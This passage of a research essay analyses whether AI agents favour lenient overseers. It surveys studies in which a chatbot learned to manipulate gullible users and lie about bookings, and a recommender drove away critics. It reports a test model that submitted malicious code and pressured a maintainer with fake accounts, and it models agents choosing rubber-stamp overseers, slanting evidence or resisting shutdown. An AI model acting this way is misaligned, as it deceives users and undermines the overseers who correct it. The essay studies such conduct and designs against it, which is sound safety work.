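This agent prefers the strict overseer because its worst outcome under her is 0. It would also rank the rubber stamp last of the five. So this kind of caution can support oversight when the overseer's verdict is binding.

The refusal to learn does more damage earlier, when the agent is finding out who is competent. Neth also points out that an agent may doubt its own ability to update its beliefs correctly, since even approximate updating can be too hard to compute and any physical machine can malfunction. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that its present overseer is worth 7, gives a 5% chance that she is worth 3, and could replace her with someone worth 5. A free check of her record would show which value is right. On average, the agent would gain 0.1 if it read the result correctly and lose 1.9 if it read the result backwards,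 so it refuses the check if it thinks the chance of misreading is above 5%. Such an agent could keep a bad overseer for as long as she seemed good to it, while refusing the evidence about outcomes that might have corrected its mistake.

Neth's second objection is that the verdict may not reflect what the person wants. The agent may mishear her, or she may be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. Engineers cannot safely hide this possibility from the agent, because an AI system that believed people never send misleading signals would do badly at many useful tasks. Neth's example is Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

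An agent that doubts its understanding of overseers will favour those it finds easy to understand. Suppose it expects to misunderstand a perfect judge 15% of the time, and to always understand a second judge who is right 90% of the time. If each action has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 10, deferring to the perfect judge is worth 6.5 on average and deferring to the second is worth 7, so the agent chooses the second. The principal benefits from this choice if the agent has correctly estimated how often it misunderstands each judge. But the agent may understand some people best simply because they resemble the people it learned from.

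A larger pool of overseers helps only if the overseers make the errors. The hotel assistant that was 90% sure of its booking would defer to anyone it believed was wrong less than about 1.2% of the time, and it might find such a person in a large enough pool. But if the assistant mishears 2% of all answers, it would get the wrong answer too often even from a perfect judge, so it books without asking anyone.

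## Do trained AI systems favour people who approve of what they do?

The results so far concern ideal value learners. Companies train real AI systems partly on people's approval, so these systems may be closer to approval seekers, which favour whoever is most likely to allow their actions. During this training, a person or another program rates the system's answers, and the system becomes more likely to give answers like the highly rated ones. A rating shows what the rater thought of an answer, which may differ from how much good the answer did. The training reinforces whatever behaviour gets approval, whether or not the resulting system wants approval.

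Researchers have found that trained systems adapt to the people who judge them, and that a system can change who those people are. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a language model picks its own judge.

### Learning whom to flatter

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four kinds of conversation, with other language models playing the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their test conversations. In each round, the simulated users rated the latest version of the chatbot, and the researchers trained it further on those ratings.

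| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Help with a booking | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a harmful act, such as trying smoking | A good experience after going ahead | To leave out the drawbacks |
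| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. At first, every simulated user gave ratings of this kind. That is unrealistic for therapy talk, because many people would rate a hard truth above flattery. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy part with a mix of users, only a minority of whom rewarded encouragement. The chatbot saw a short description of each user, which implied that they were either gullible and dependent on the chatbot or able to make their own decisions.

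Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to single out the manipulable users when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

Such a small minority is enough if the chatbot can tell who belongs to it. Suppose 2% of users are gullible and that, compared with honest advice, encouraging a harmful wish gains 1 unit of approval from a gullible user and loses 1 from anyone else. A chatbot that encouraged everyone would change its average approval by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96. One that identified the gullible users and encouraged only them would gain 0.02. If the minority shrinks, so does the gain, but it never becomes a loss.

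If the chatbot could also choose whom to talk to, it would pick a gullible user every time and gain 1 per conversation, fifty times as much. The experiment did not offer this choice, so it shows how a system treats lenient judges but not whether it would seek them out. Williams and colleagues also point out that paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about who will rate it. That reason would no longer apply to a system that chose its own reviewer, since it would need some information about the candidates.

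The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the chatbot's harmful behaviour in therapy conversations barely declined, although the chatbot scored better on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Those tests were a poor guide to harmful behaviour, since a chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were manipulable scored about the same on them as it had before training.

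The second remedy used a stronger language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some cases, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped it from lying about failed bookings. It learned instead to manipulate users by steering them away from booking, which is harder to detect, and both the users and the filter let this through.

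All the users were simulated, and the models were small. The same kinds of behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest version, with 27 billion parameters. The researchers also tried rewarding the chatbot over conversations of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to show whether planning further ahead makes manipulation worse.

### Losing the users who are hard to please

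A system can also end up with more favourable judges because the others leave. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) simulates a news service whose recommender learns to predict which article each user will click. Users become more likely to return if they like the top article and less likely if they dislike it. Seeing an article on a topic also increases a user's interest in that topic. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by learning users' interests better, by changing those interests, or by losing the users whose clicks it predicts badly.

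The simulation had some change in the audience built in. To test whether a different training method would increase it, the researchers added *population-based training*. This method trains several learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and then randomly adjusts settings such as the speed of learning. They used 20 recommenders, compared them every ten steps and ran 20 trials with and without the method.

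With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and both the mix of users and their interests changed faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the method caused more change above 60% accuracy and less change below it.

Krueger and colleagues isolated the cause in a simpler game. In each round, cooperating lowers the agent's reward by ½ now and raises its next reward by 1. An agent trained to maximise only its current reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training almost none did. When the researchers added population-based training with large populations, agents often cooperated, because those that had cooperated in earlier rounds scored better and were copied. Q-learning, a common learning method, produced the same behaviour in three of five runs without any copying,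 because it counted the benefit of having cooperated in the previous round as a benefit of cooperating now.

A system trained only to maximise its next rating may still learn behaviour that raises its later ones. Suppose a company tries out several versions of a chatbot for a month and keeps the one with the best ratings. If 80 users approve of 90% of one version's answers and 20 critics approve of 40%, its average approval is 80%. A version that drives away the critics would score 90% without pleasing anyone more, and the company would keep it.

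To fix this, the researchers moved the learners between parallel copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited the next one to arrive. This nearly eliminated the problem in most versions of the simple game but did not work well in the news simulation.

### Pressure on a gatekeeper

In July 2026, an AI model under test pressured a real person who had the power to refuse it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and some safeguards off. The model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer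 to accept it (AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The maintainer, who had already rejected the code, rejected it again (Infobae, *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real*, 2026).

The case shows a model treating the maintainer's refusal as an obstacle, where a value learner would have taken it as a reason to doubt the action. It doesn't show what kind of overseer the model would prefer, because the maintainer was a gatekeeper whom the model had neither chosen nor been asked to serve. It also doesn't show that the model valued approval for its own sake. Anthropic found that the model was still working on its assigned task, and any agent that is certain of its goal has a reason to press someone who stands in the way.

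This behaviour varied between models. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A model's answers about a gatekeeper's interests can therefore be a poor guide to how it will treat the gatekeeper.

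### A test with three reviewers

The programs in earlier sections that chose their teachers were built to serve a shared utility function, so their choices tell us little about the effects of training on approval. The prompts in *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) are more relevant. They let a model choose one, two or three points, but choosing three brings a period of human oversight, whose stated length varies. This could show how much a model would give up to avoid oversight, but the model can't choose its overseer. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026), fixed rules decide when a reviewer can overrule an agent, so the agent has no choice there either.

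Researchers could test this directly by giving a model programming problems and letting it choose which reviewer decides whether its solution goes ahead. As with the ±10 action, a correct solution gains 10 if it goes ahead and a wrong one loses 10. The lax reviewer again lets through half of the wrong solutions, and the strict one blocks half of the correct ones. The well-informed reviewer is right about 90% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones. If the model thinks its solution is correct with probability p, the reviewers compare as follows.

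| Reviewer | Expected value | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Lax | 15p − 5 | 0.5 + 0.5p |
| Strict | 5p | 0.5p |
| Well-informed | 10p − 1 | 0.1 + 0.8p |

A value learner chooses the strict reviewer when p is below 20%, the well-informed one between 20% and 80%, and the lax one above 80%. A pure approval seeker always chooses the lax reviewer. On easy problems both would choose the lax reviewer, so researchers need to vary how sure the model is in order to distinguish them.

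The points at which a model switches reviewers would also reveal a weaker taste for approval, such as the approval bonus described earlier.

| Bonus for approval | Strict reviewer chosen | Well-informed reviewer chosen | Lax reviewer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 20% | 20–80% | above 80% |
| 2 | below 14% | 14–73% | above 73% |
| 5 | below 8% | 8–57% | above 57% |
| 10 or more | never | never | always |

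Overconfidence could again produce similar results, so the researchers would need to measure the model's confidence separately. They could let it choose between submitting some solutions without review and withdrawing them. If a correct solution gains 10 and a wrong one loses L, submitting is worthwhile when p, the probability that the solution is correct, is above L/(10 + L). That threshold is 20% for a loss of 2.5, 50% for a loss of 10 and 80% for a loss of 40. No reviewer is involved, so a preference for approval should not affect these choices.

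Researchers could create the strict and lenient reviewers with instructions from *SLMJury* (2026), which tell a language model either to lower the score when in doubt or to give partial credit. The well-informed reviewer could be the same model with access to test results that are right 90% of the time. Researchers would need to measure how each reviewer behaves, because instructions can have side effects. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, an explicit menu of actions stopped one of two reviewing models from making good decisions worse, but also caused it to miss useful corrections.

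AI judges differ in leniency even without special instructions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compared three judges scoring other models' predictions against what actually happened. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient in all seven subject areas and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the strictest, but all three ranked the models in nearly the same order. An AI system seeking approval could therefore raise its scores a lot by choosing its judge, even if the judges largely agree about which work is better.

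Using different companies' models as reviewers would complicate the test, however, because a judge may favour related models. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which simulated customer complaints, all four judges favoured models from their own family, but *VirtualCrime* (2026) found no such bias when four judges scored 374 turns of simulated criminal activity. It is safest to build all three reviewers from one model unrelated to the one being tested.

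The researchers should also rely more on the model's choices than on its explanations. When Williams and colleagues let their chatbot reason privately before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. A model could similarly justify choosing the lax reviewer as good for the principal.

Stating the payoffs in the prompt would test whether a model can follow them, not what it prefers when they aren't stated. A second version of the test could therefore give the model only the reviewers' past records and ask it to do the job well.

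To find out whether training on approval causes a preference for lenient reviewers, researchers could train two copies of the same model. One would earn reward when a reviewer accepted its work, and the other when the work passed hidden tests. Both would then choose among the three reviewers on a new kind of task. Neither copy should choose its reviewer during training. Otherwise, the first would learn to pick the lenient one because that choice earned more reward, and the researchers could not tell whether rewarding approval would have produced the preference without that practice.

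## Which rules for appointing overseers remove the incentive?

Suppose the ±10 action has a 0.6 chance of being good, and the principal has given the off switch to the strict overseer, who is worth 3. The other candidates are the perfect overseer (worth 6), the lax one (4), the rubber stamp (2) and the coin-flipper (1). The agent cannot bypass whoever holds the switch. If the agent may choose any overseer, a value learner appoints the perfect one and the principal gains 3, while an approval seeker appoints the rubber stamp and she loses 1.

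Researchers have proposed several rules to stop an AI system from influencing its own shutdown, its goals or its users. They did not design these rules for the choice of an overseer, so the payoffs below come from applying the rules to the example.

### Putting the appointment out of reach

The simplest rule is that the principal appoints the overseer and the agent has no say. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, would call such an appointment unriggable because the agent expects the same overseer whatever it does. The overseer's identity therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer one plan to another. Both kinds of agent stay with the strict overseer, and the principal gets 3.

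A real lock makes interference difficult but not impossible. If the agent has a 10% chance of getting past it, an attempt is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to a value learner, which will try if the expected loss from trying is smaller than that. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, think it unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist its creators but cannot. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil.

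Armstrong and O'Rourke also offer a way to remove the incentive. They prove that an agent that gets a constant reward whenever some unriggable event happens will behave as if that event were impossible. Suppose a sealed draw picks 1% of cases in which the principal restores her own appointee, and the agent's score depends on its behaviour only in those cases. The agent then plans as if the principal will always restore her appointee, so even an easy attempt to replace the strict overseer gains it nothing. The draw has to stay sealed, because an agent that finds out its case was not drawn will get the same score whatever it does and has no reason to behave well.

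### Letting the agent recommend

The principal could let the agent propose a successor and leave the decision to the current overseer. Suppose the strict overseer judges proposals as she judges actions, accepting half of those that would help the principal and rejecting all harmful ones. A value learner proposes the perfect overseer, so the principal expects ½ × 6 + ½ × 3 = 4.5.

An approval-seeking agent would prefer the rubber-stamp candidate, but an overseer who knows that candidate's value will refuse him. The agent does best by proposing the lax candidate, which raises its chance of approval from 30% to 55%, allowing for the risk of refusal. The principal's expected payoff is then 3.5, so even this agent's advice helps her.

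That result depends on the strict overseer knowing the candidates. If the agent supplies the evidence, it can show her ten good actions that the rubber stamp allowed and leave out the bad ones, so that he looks perfect even though every case is real. She accepts him half of the time, which raises the agent's chance of approval to 65%. The principal then expects 2.5, less than if the agent had had no say.

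Engineers might penalise deception, but Soares and colleagues argue that a penalty only makes an agent search for ways of changing people's beliefs that the definition of deception doesn't cover. A selective record may well be one such way. It would be safer for the overseer to draw the cases herself at random, because ten random cases would all be good only 0.6% of the time. A value learner also has an incentive to slant the evidence, because the strict overseer rejects half of its good proposals and reliably getting her approval would be worth 1.5 to it.

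### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Compensation changes what the agent gains from the choice. If j is the appointed overseer and the agent chooses i instead, it receives a correction equal to the difference between them:

Vᵢ + (Vⱼ − Vᵢ) = Vⱼ

The agent gets 6 − 3 = 3 from appointing the perfect overseer, 2 + 1 = 3 from appointing the rubber stamp, and 3 from keeping the strict one.

The idea comes from *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which describes a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. Such an AI would normally try to seize the detonator first. Armstrong takes an event with two possible outcomes and adjusts the AI's utility in one of them, subtracting that outcome's average utility and adding the average of the other. The AI then expects the same utility from both outcomes and has no reason to interfere with the detonator.

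Soares and colleagues show that an agent has an incentive to interfere with its own shutdown if the compensation for it is too small or too large. In their model, a button switches the agent from its ordinary goal to shutting down. With too little compensation, the agent will accept a loss to prevent a press, and with too much, it will accept a loss to cause one and might do harm on purpose so that its programmers press the button. The same problem arises with overseers. If the agent receives 1 too much for a move to the perfect overseer, it has a reason to accept a loss of up to 1 to bring the move about, perhaps by making the strict overseer look incompetent. If it receives 1 too little, it has a reason to accept a loss of up to 1 to stop the principal from making the move.

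The engineers also have to calculate the compensation from the agent's own values. Suppose they assume a value learner but have built an approval seeker that counts each approval as 1. The agent then gets 0.5 from the coin-flipper's approvals and 2 in compensation, more than it would get with anyone else in the pool, so it appoints the overseer who is worst for the principal. The correct compensation for this agent would be 0.3 minus its chance of approval under the person it chose.

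Even a correctly compensated agent is indifferent between overseers, so a tiny advantage can determine which one it appoints. If the coin-flipper answers slightly faster and saves 0.01, the agent appoints him and the principal's payoff falls to 1. A small penalty for changing overseers would prevent this, but it would not make the agent protect a good overseer. An uncompensated value learner under the perfect overseer would give up as much as 4 to stop an intruder from handing the switch to the rubber stamp, while a compensated one would give up nothing because the correction makes up the loss.

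The agent also has no reason to prepare a newcomer. If a briefing would raise her value from 4 to 6, the compensation falls by 2 and the agent still gets 3. The note *indifference utility functions* sets out a version in which the correction equals the value the agent expects if people press the button and the change fails, minus the value it expects if the change goes through. An agent with that correction plans as if the change will fail.

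Compensation can also help when the agent serves whoever holds the switch. Such an agent expected 0.5 under Ann and 5 under Bob. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that a one-off correction, here 0.5 − 5 = −4.5, makes an agent pursue the old goal fully before the change and the new goal fully afterwards. In their example, a robot must give wristbands to adults at a concert, and later earns rewards by selling drinks to anyone who wears one. The correction stops it from giving everybody a wristband, so it gives them only to people who look old enough and still serves whoever has one.

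They warn that the arrangement is not stable, because the agent would lose nothing by deleting the correction. They suggest cancelling slightly less than all of the new reward. If the correction cancels 99% of what Bob brings, the agent expects 0.55 under Bob and 0.5 under Ann, so this stability leaves the agent with a small incentive to replace Ann.

Other faults depend on the details. According to a LessWrong wiki entry, also called *utility indifference*, researchers now believe that one version is flawed, and a minus sign in front of a utility function is a warning. The sign causes trouble here if the engineers rely on the agent's report of what the perfect overseer is worth. If the agent reports 4 instead of 6, it collects 6 + 3 − 4 = 5 rather than 3. Carey adds that a naive form of compensation, set only once the agent has reached the point of shutdown, also fails to make the agent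 pass its off switch on to the subagents it builds.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs agents that provably meet all of Soares and colleagues' requirements for a shutdown button, plus one more. But it also describes a case in which such an agent is less open to correction than people would like.

### Ignoring gains that come through the overseer

Instead of paying the agent back, engineers could leave the gain out of its calculation. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do this for what they call *delicate* parts of the world, for which it is hard to write down a good reward and easy to do harm by deliberate influence. The agent scores each action a as if the delicate part, Z, had developed as it would have under a default action ā:

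score(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)]

Here Z is the identity of the overseer, and the default is to leave the appointment unchanged. The agent scores every plan as if the strict overseer held the switch. Appointing the perfect overseer therefore scores 3 minus any utility lost in making the change, so a value learner gains nothing from it. An approval seeker scores every appointment at 30%, the agent's current chance of approval.

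In the paper's example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the short path, and an ordinary agent pushes them into the river. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path, since it can now treat the river as the person's starting position. An agent with this objective would likewise accept a new overseer, whether the principal or a thief appointed them. If it accidentally installed an overseer who approves everything, it would take full advantage of that.

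The method's main weakness is accidents. According to Farquhar and colleagues, it gives safety only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. Suppose the agent also plans staff rotas, and the cheapest rota puts the coin-flipper on duty. The agent ignores that effect and picks the rota. Farquhar and colleagues compare the method with making people type a file's name before deleting it, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop anyone who wants to delete the file. Engineers could combine the two protections, using the path-specific objective to remove the motive and a confirmation step for every change of overseer to catch accidents.

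They tested the method in the simulated news service of Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as delicate. Over 100 runs, it slowed the drift in those interests without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some. They deliberately did not treat loyalty, which determines which users keep coming back, as delicate, and the method did not appreciably change it. Loyalty is the closer parallel to choosing an overseer, so the experiment does not test whether the method would work for that choice.

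Engineers also have to decide which aspects of the overseer to count as delicate. If only her identity counts, an approval seeker that can't replace a strict overseer can still try to change her opinions, and getting her to approve everything is worth as much to it as appointing someone who does. Fixed appointment and compensation don't prevent this either. If her judgement counts too, a value learner no longer has a reason to teach her to recognise the good actions that she now blocks. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what is delicate a complicated ethical decision. It is also hard to estimate what would have happened under the default. Beyond a single step, engineers can't work this out from experiments alone, though they can with a simulation.

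### Ranking access to the switch above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five objectives in order of priority: waiting for the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The agent maximises a weighted sum,

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

with gaps between the weights large enough that no gain on the task can make up for a failure higher on the list. If the task is worth at most 10 either way, as in the running example, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 can satisfy the conditions. Nayebi proves that in a single round such an agent always waits, however noisy the human is.

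The agent would therefore wait even for the coin-flipper. But the second objective measures only whether a press would still shut the agent down, so the rubber stamp satisfies it even though he never presses the switch. If the agent first picks an overseer and then plays Nayebi's game, all five candidates can tie on the first four objectives, and the task objective determines which one the agent appoints. A value learner appoints the perfect overseer. Nayebi suggests an ordinary task score learned from human or AI feedback, and if that score rewards approval, the agent appoints the rubber stamp.

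Designers could repair this by making the second objective require that the principal's appointee hold the switch. Replacing that appointee then subtracts 23 from the weighted sum, and appointing the perfect overseer adds only 3, so both kinds of agent keep the strict overseer. But an objective that named the strict overseer would give the agent a strong reason to stop the principal from replacing her.

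When an agent waits for its overseer's decision, the outcome still depends on the overseer's judgment. If the action has only a 0.4 chance of being good, a value learner under the rubber stamp shuts itself down. Nayebi's agent may not, because shutting itself down counts against its first objective. If it waits instead, the rubber stamp allows the action, and the principal's expected payoff is −2. Nayebi shows that an agent can be correctable without being beneficial, and guarantees a benefit only if the human is vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense.

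The guarantees for many rounds are weaker than they look. One of them requires the safety margin on the fourth objective to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is how much the agent values each round relative to the one before. The margin is smaller than α₄ and the sum is more than 4α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below one ninth, and few useful agents discount future rounds that heavily.

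Another rule, based on vigilance, would let the agent choose its overseer, but only from people who never let a harmful action through. None of these papers proposes it. In the example, that leaves the strict and perfect overseers. A value learner appoints the perfect one. An approval seeker does too, because the perfect overseer approves 60% of actions and the strict one 30%. This result doesn't depend on the numbers, because when nobody in the pool approves harmful actions, one overseer can approve more than another only by approving more good actions, and a perfect overseer already approves all of those.

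The difficulty is now in testing the candidates. If someone who allowed every good action and a tenth of the bad ones passed the test, the approval seeker would choose that person, and the principal would lose 0.4. An ignorant person who approves in good faith could do much more damage.

### When more autonomy cannot hurt the human

The Oversight Game of Overman and Bayati approaches the problem from the other side. They look for conditions under which the agent's own gain from acting without asking never comes at the human's expense. They require the interaction to be a *potential game*, which means that the two players' payoffs share a common part, Φ:

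agent's payoff = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's policy

human's payoff = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's policy

They also assume that the human's separate term does not fall when the agent stops asking in some situation, which excludes people who benefit simply from being asked.

If the human's policy stays the same, the agent's separate term does too, so any gain the agent makes by acting instead of asking must come from a rise in Φ. The human's payoff also contains Φ, and her separate term has not fallen, so she cannot be worse off.

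That argument fails if the human changes, because the agent's separate term may change with her. Suppose the agent's payoff is Φ, the principal's utility, plus 20 times the probability that its current overseer would approve, whether or not it asks. Under the strict overseer, asking is worth 3 + 6 = 9 and acting is worth 2 + 6 = 8, so the agent asks, and the theorem holds. Under the rubber stamp, the agent gets 2 + 20 = 22. It therefore gains 13 by replacing the strict overseer with the rubber stamp, while the principal loses 1.

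The guarantee still holds if the agent and the principal have identical rewards and the new overseer leaves those rewards unchanged, but then the agent is just a value learner. An approximate version holds more generally. Overman and Bayati show that if each player's reward per step differs from a shared reward by at most κ, a move to autonomy that benefits the agent harms the human by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). Their proof requires only that the rewards be close, so it also covers a change of overseer. But the bound is loose. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, it allows a loss of 4, which is more than the strict overseer is worth.

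Overman and Bayati also trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model with a shared reward, one as the agent and one as the human. The tasks involved tools such as email and smart locks. In risky situations the agent asked 99.4% of the time and its partner stepped in 99.8% of the time; in safe ones the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. The experiment did not test the agent with a partner it hadn't trained with. If a new partner approved everything and asking reduced the agent's reward, the agent's best response would be to stop asking.

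### Comparing the rules

The table shows which overseer each agent ends up with and the principal's expected payoff when the action has a 0.6 chance of being good. Ties go to the strict overseer.

| Rule | Value learner | Approval seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | perfect, 6 | rubber stamp, 2 |
| Free choice among people who never allow harm | perfect, 6 | perfect, 6 |
| Appointment out of reach | strict, 3 | strict, 3 |
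| Recommendation to a well-informed overseer | perfect half the time, 4.5 | lax half the time, 3.5 |
| Recommendation with evidence chosen by the agent | perfect half the time, 4.5 | rubber stamp half the time, 2.5 |
| Compensation based on the agent's values | strict, 3 | strict, 3 |
| Compensation based on the principal's values | strict, 3 | coin-flipper, 1 |
| Path-specific objective | strict, 3 | strict, 3 |
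| Ranked objectives as published | perfect, 6 | rubber stamp, 2 |
| Ranked objectives that protect the appointee | strict, 3 | strict, 3 |

Free choice, recommendation with evidence chosen by the agent, compensation based on the principal's values, and the published ranking work only if the agent is a value learner. If it is an approval seeker, each of these rules leaves the principal with less than the 3 she started with. The other rules don't need a value learner. However, compensation, path-specific objectives and ranked objectives require engineers to write or correct the agent's objective, which they can't do directly for a system whose goals came from training. Engineers can still control who appoints the overseer, who may be a candidate and who supplies the evidence.

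Most of the rules that work for both agents give up the gain of 3 that a value learner would have achieved by appointing the perfect overseer. If 60% of the actions are good, a fixed appointment is better for the principal than free choice only when the agent has more than a 75% chance of being an approval seeker. If only 20% are good, the strict overseer is worth 1, the perfect one 2 and the rubber stamp −6, so a fixed appointment is better once that chance exceeds 12.5%.
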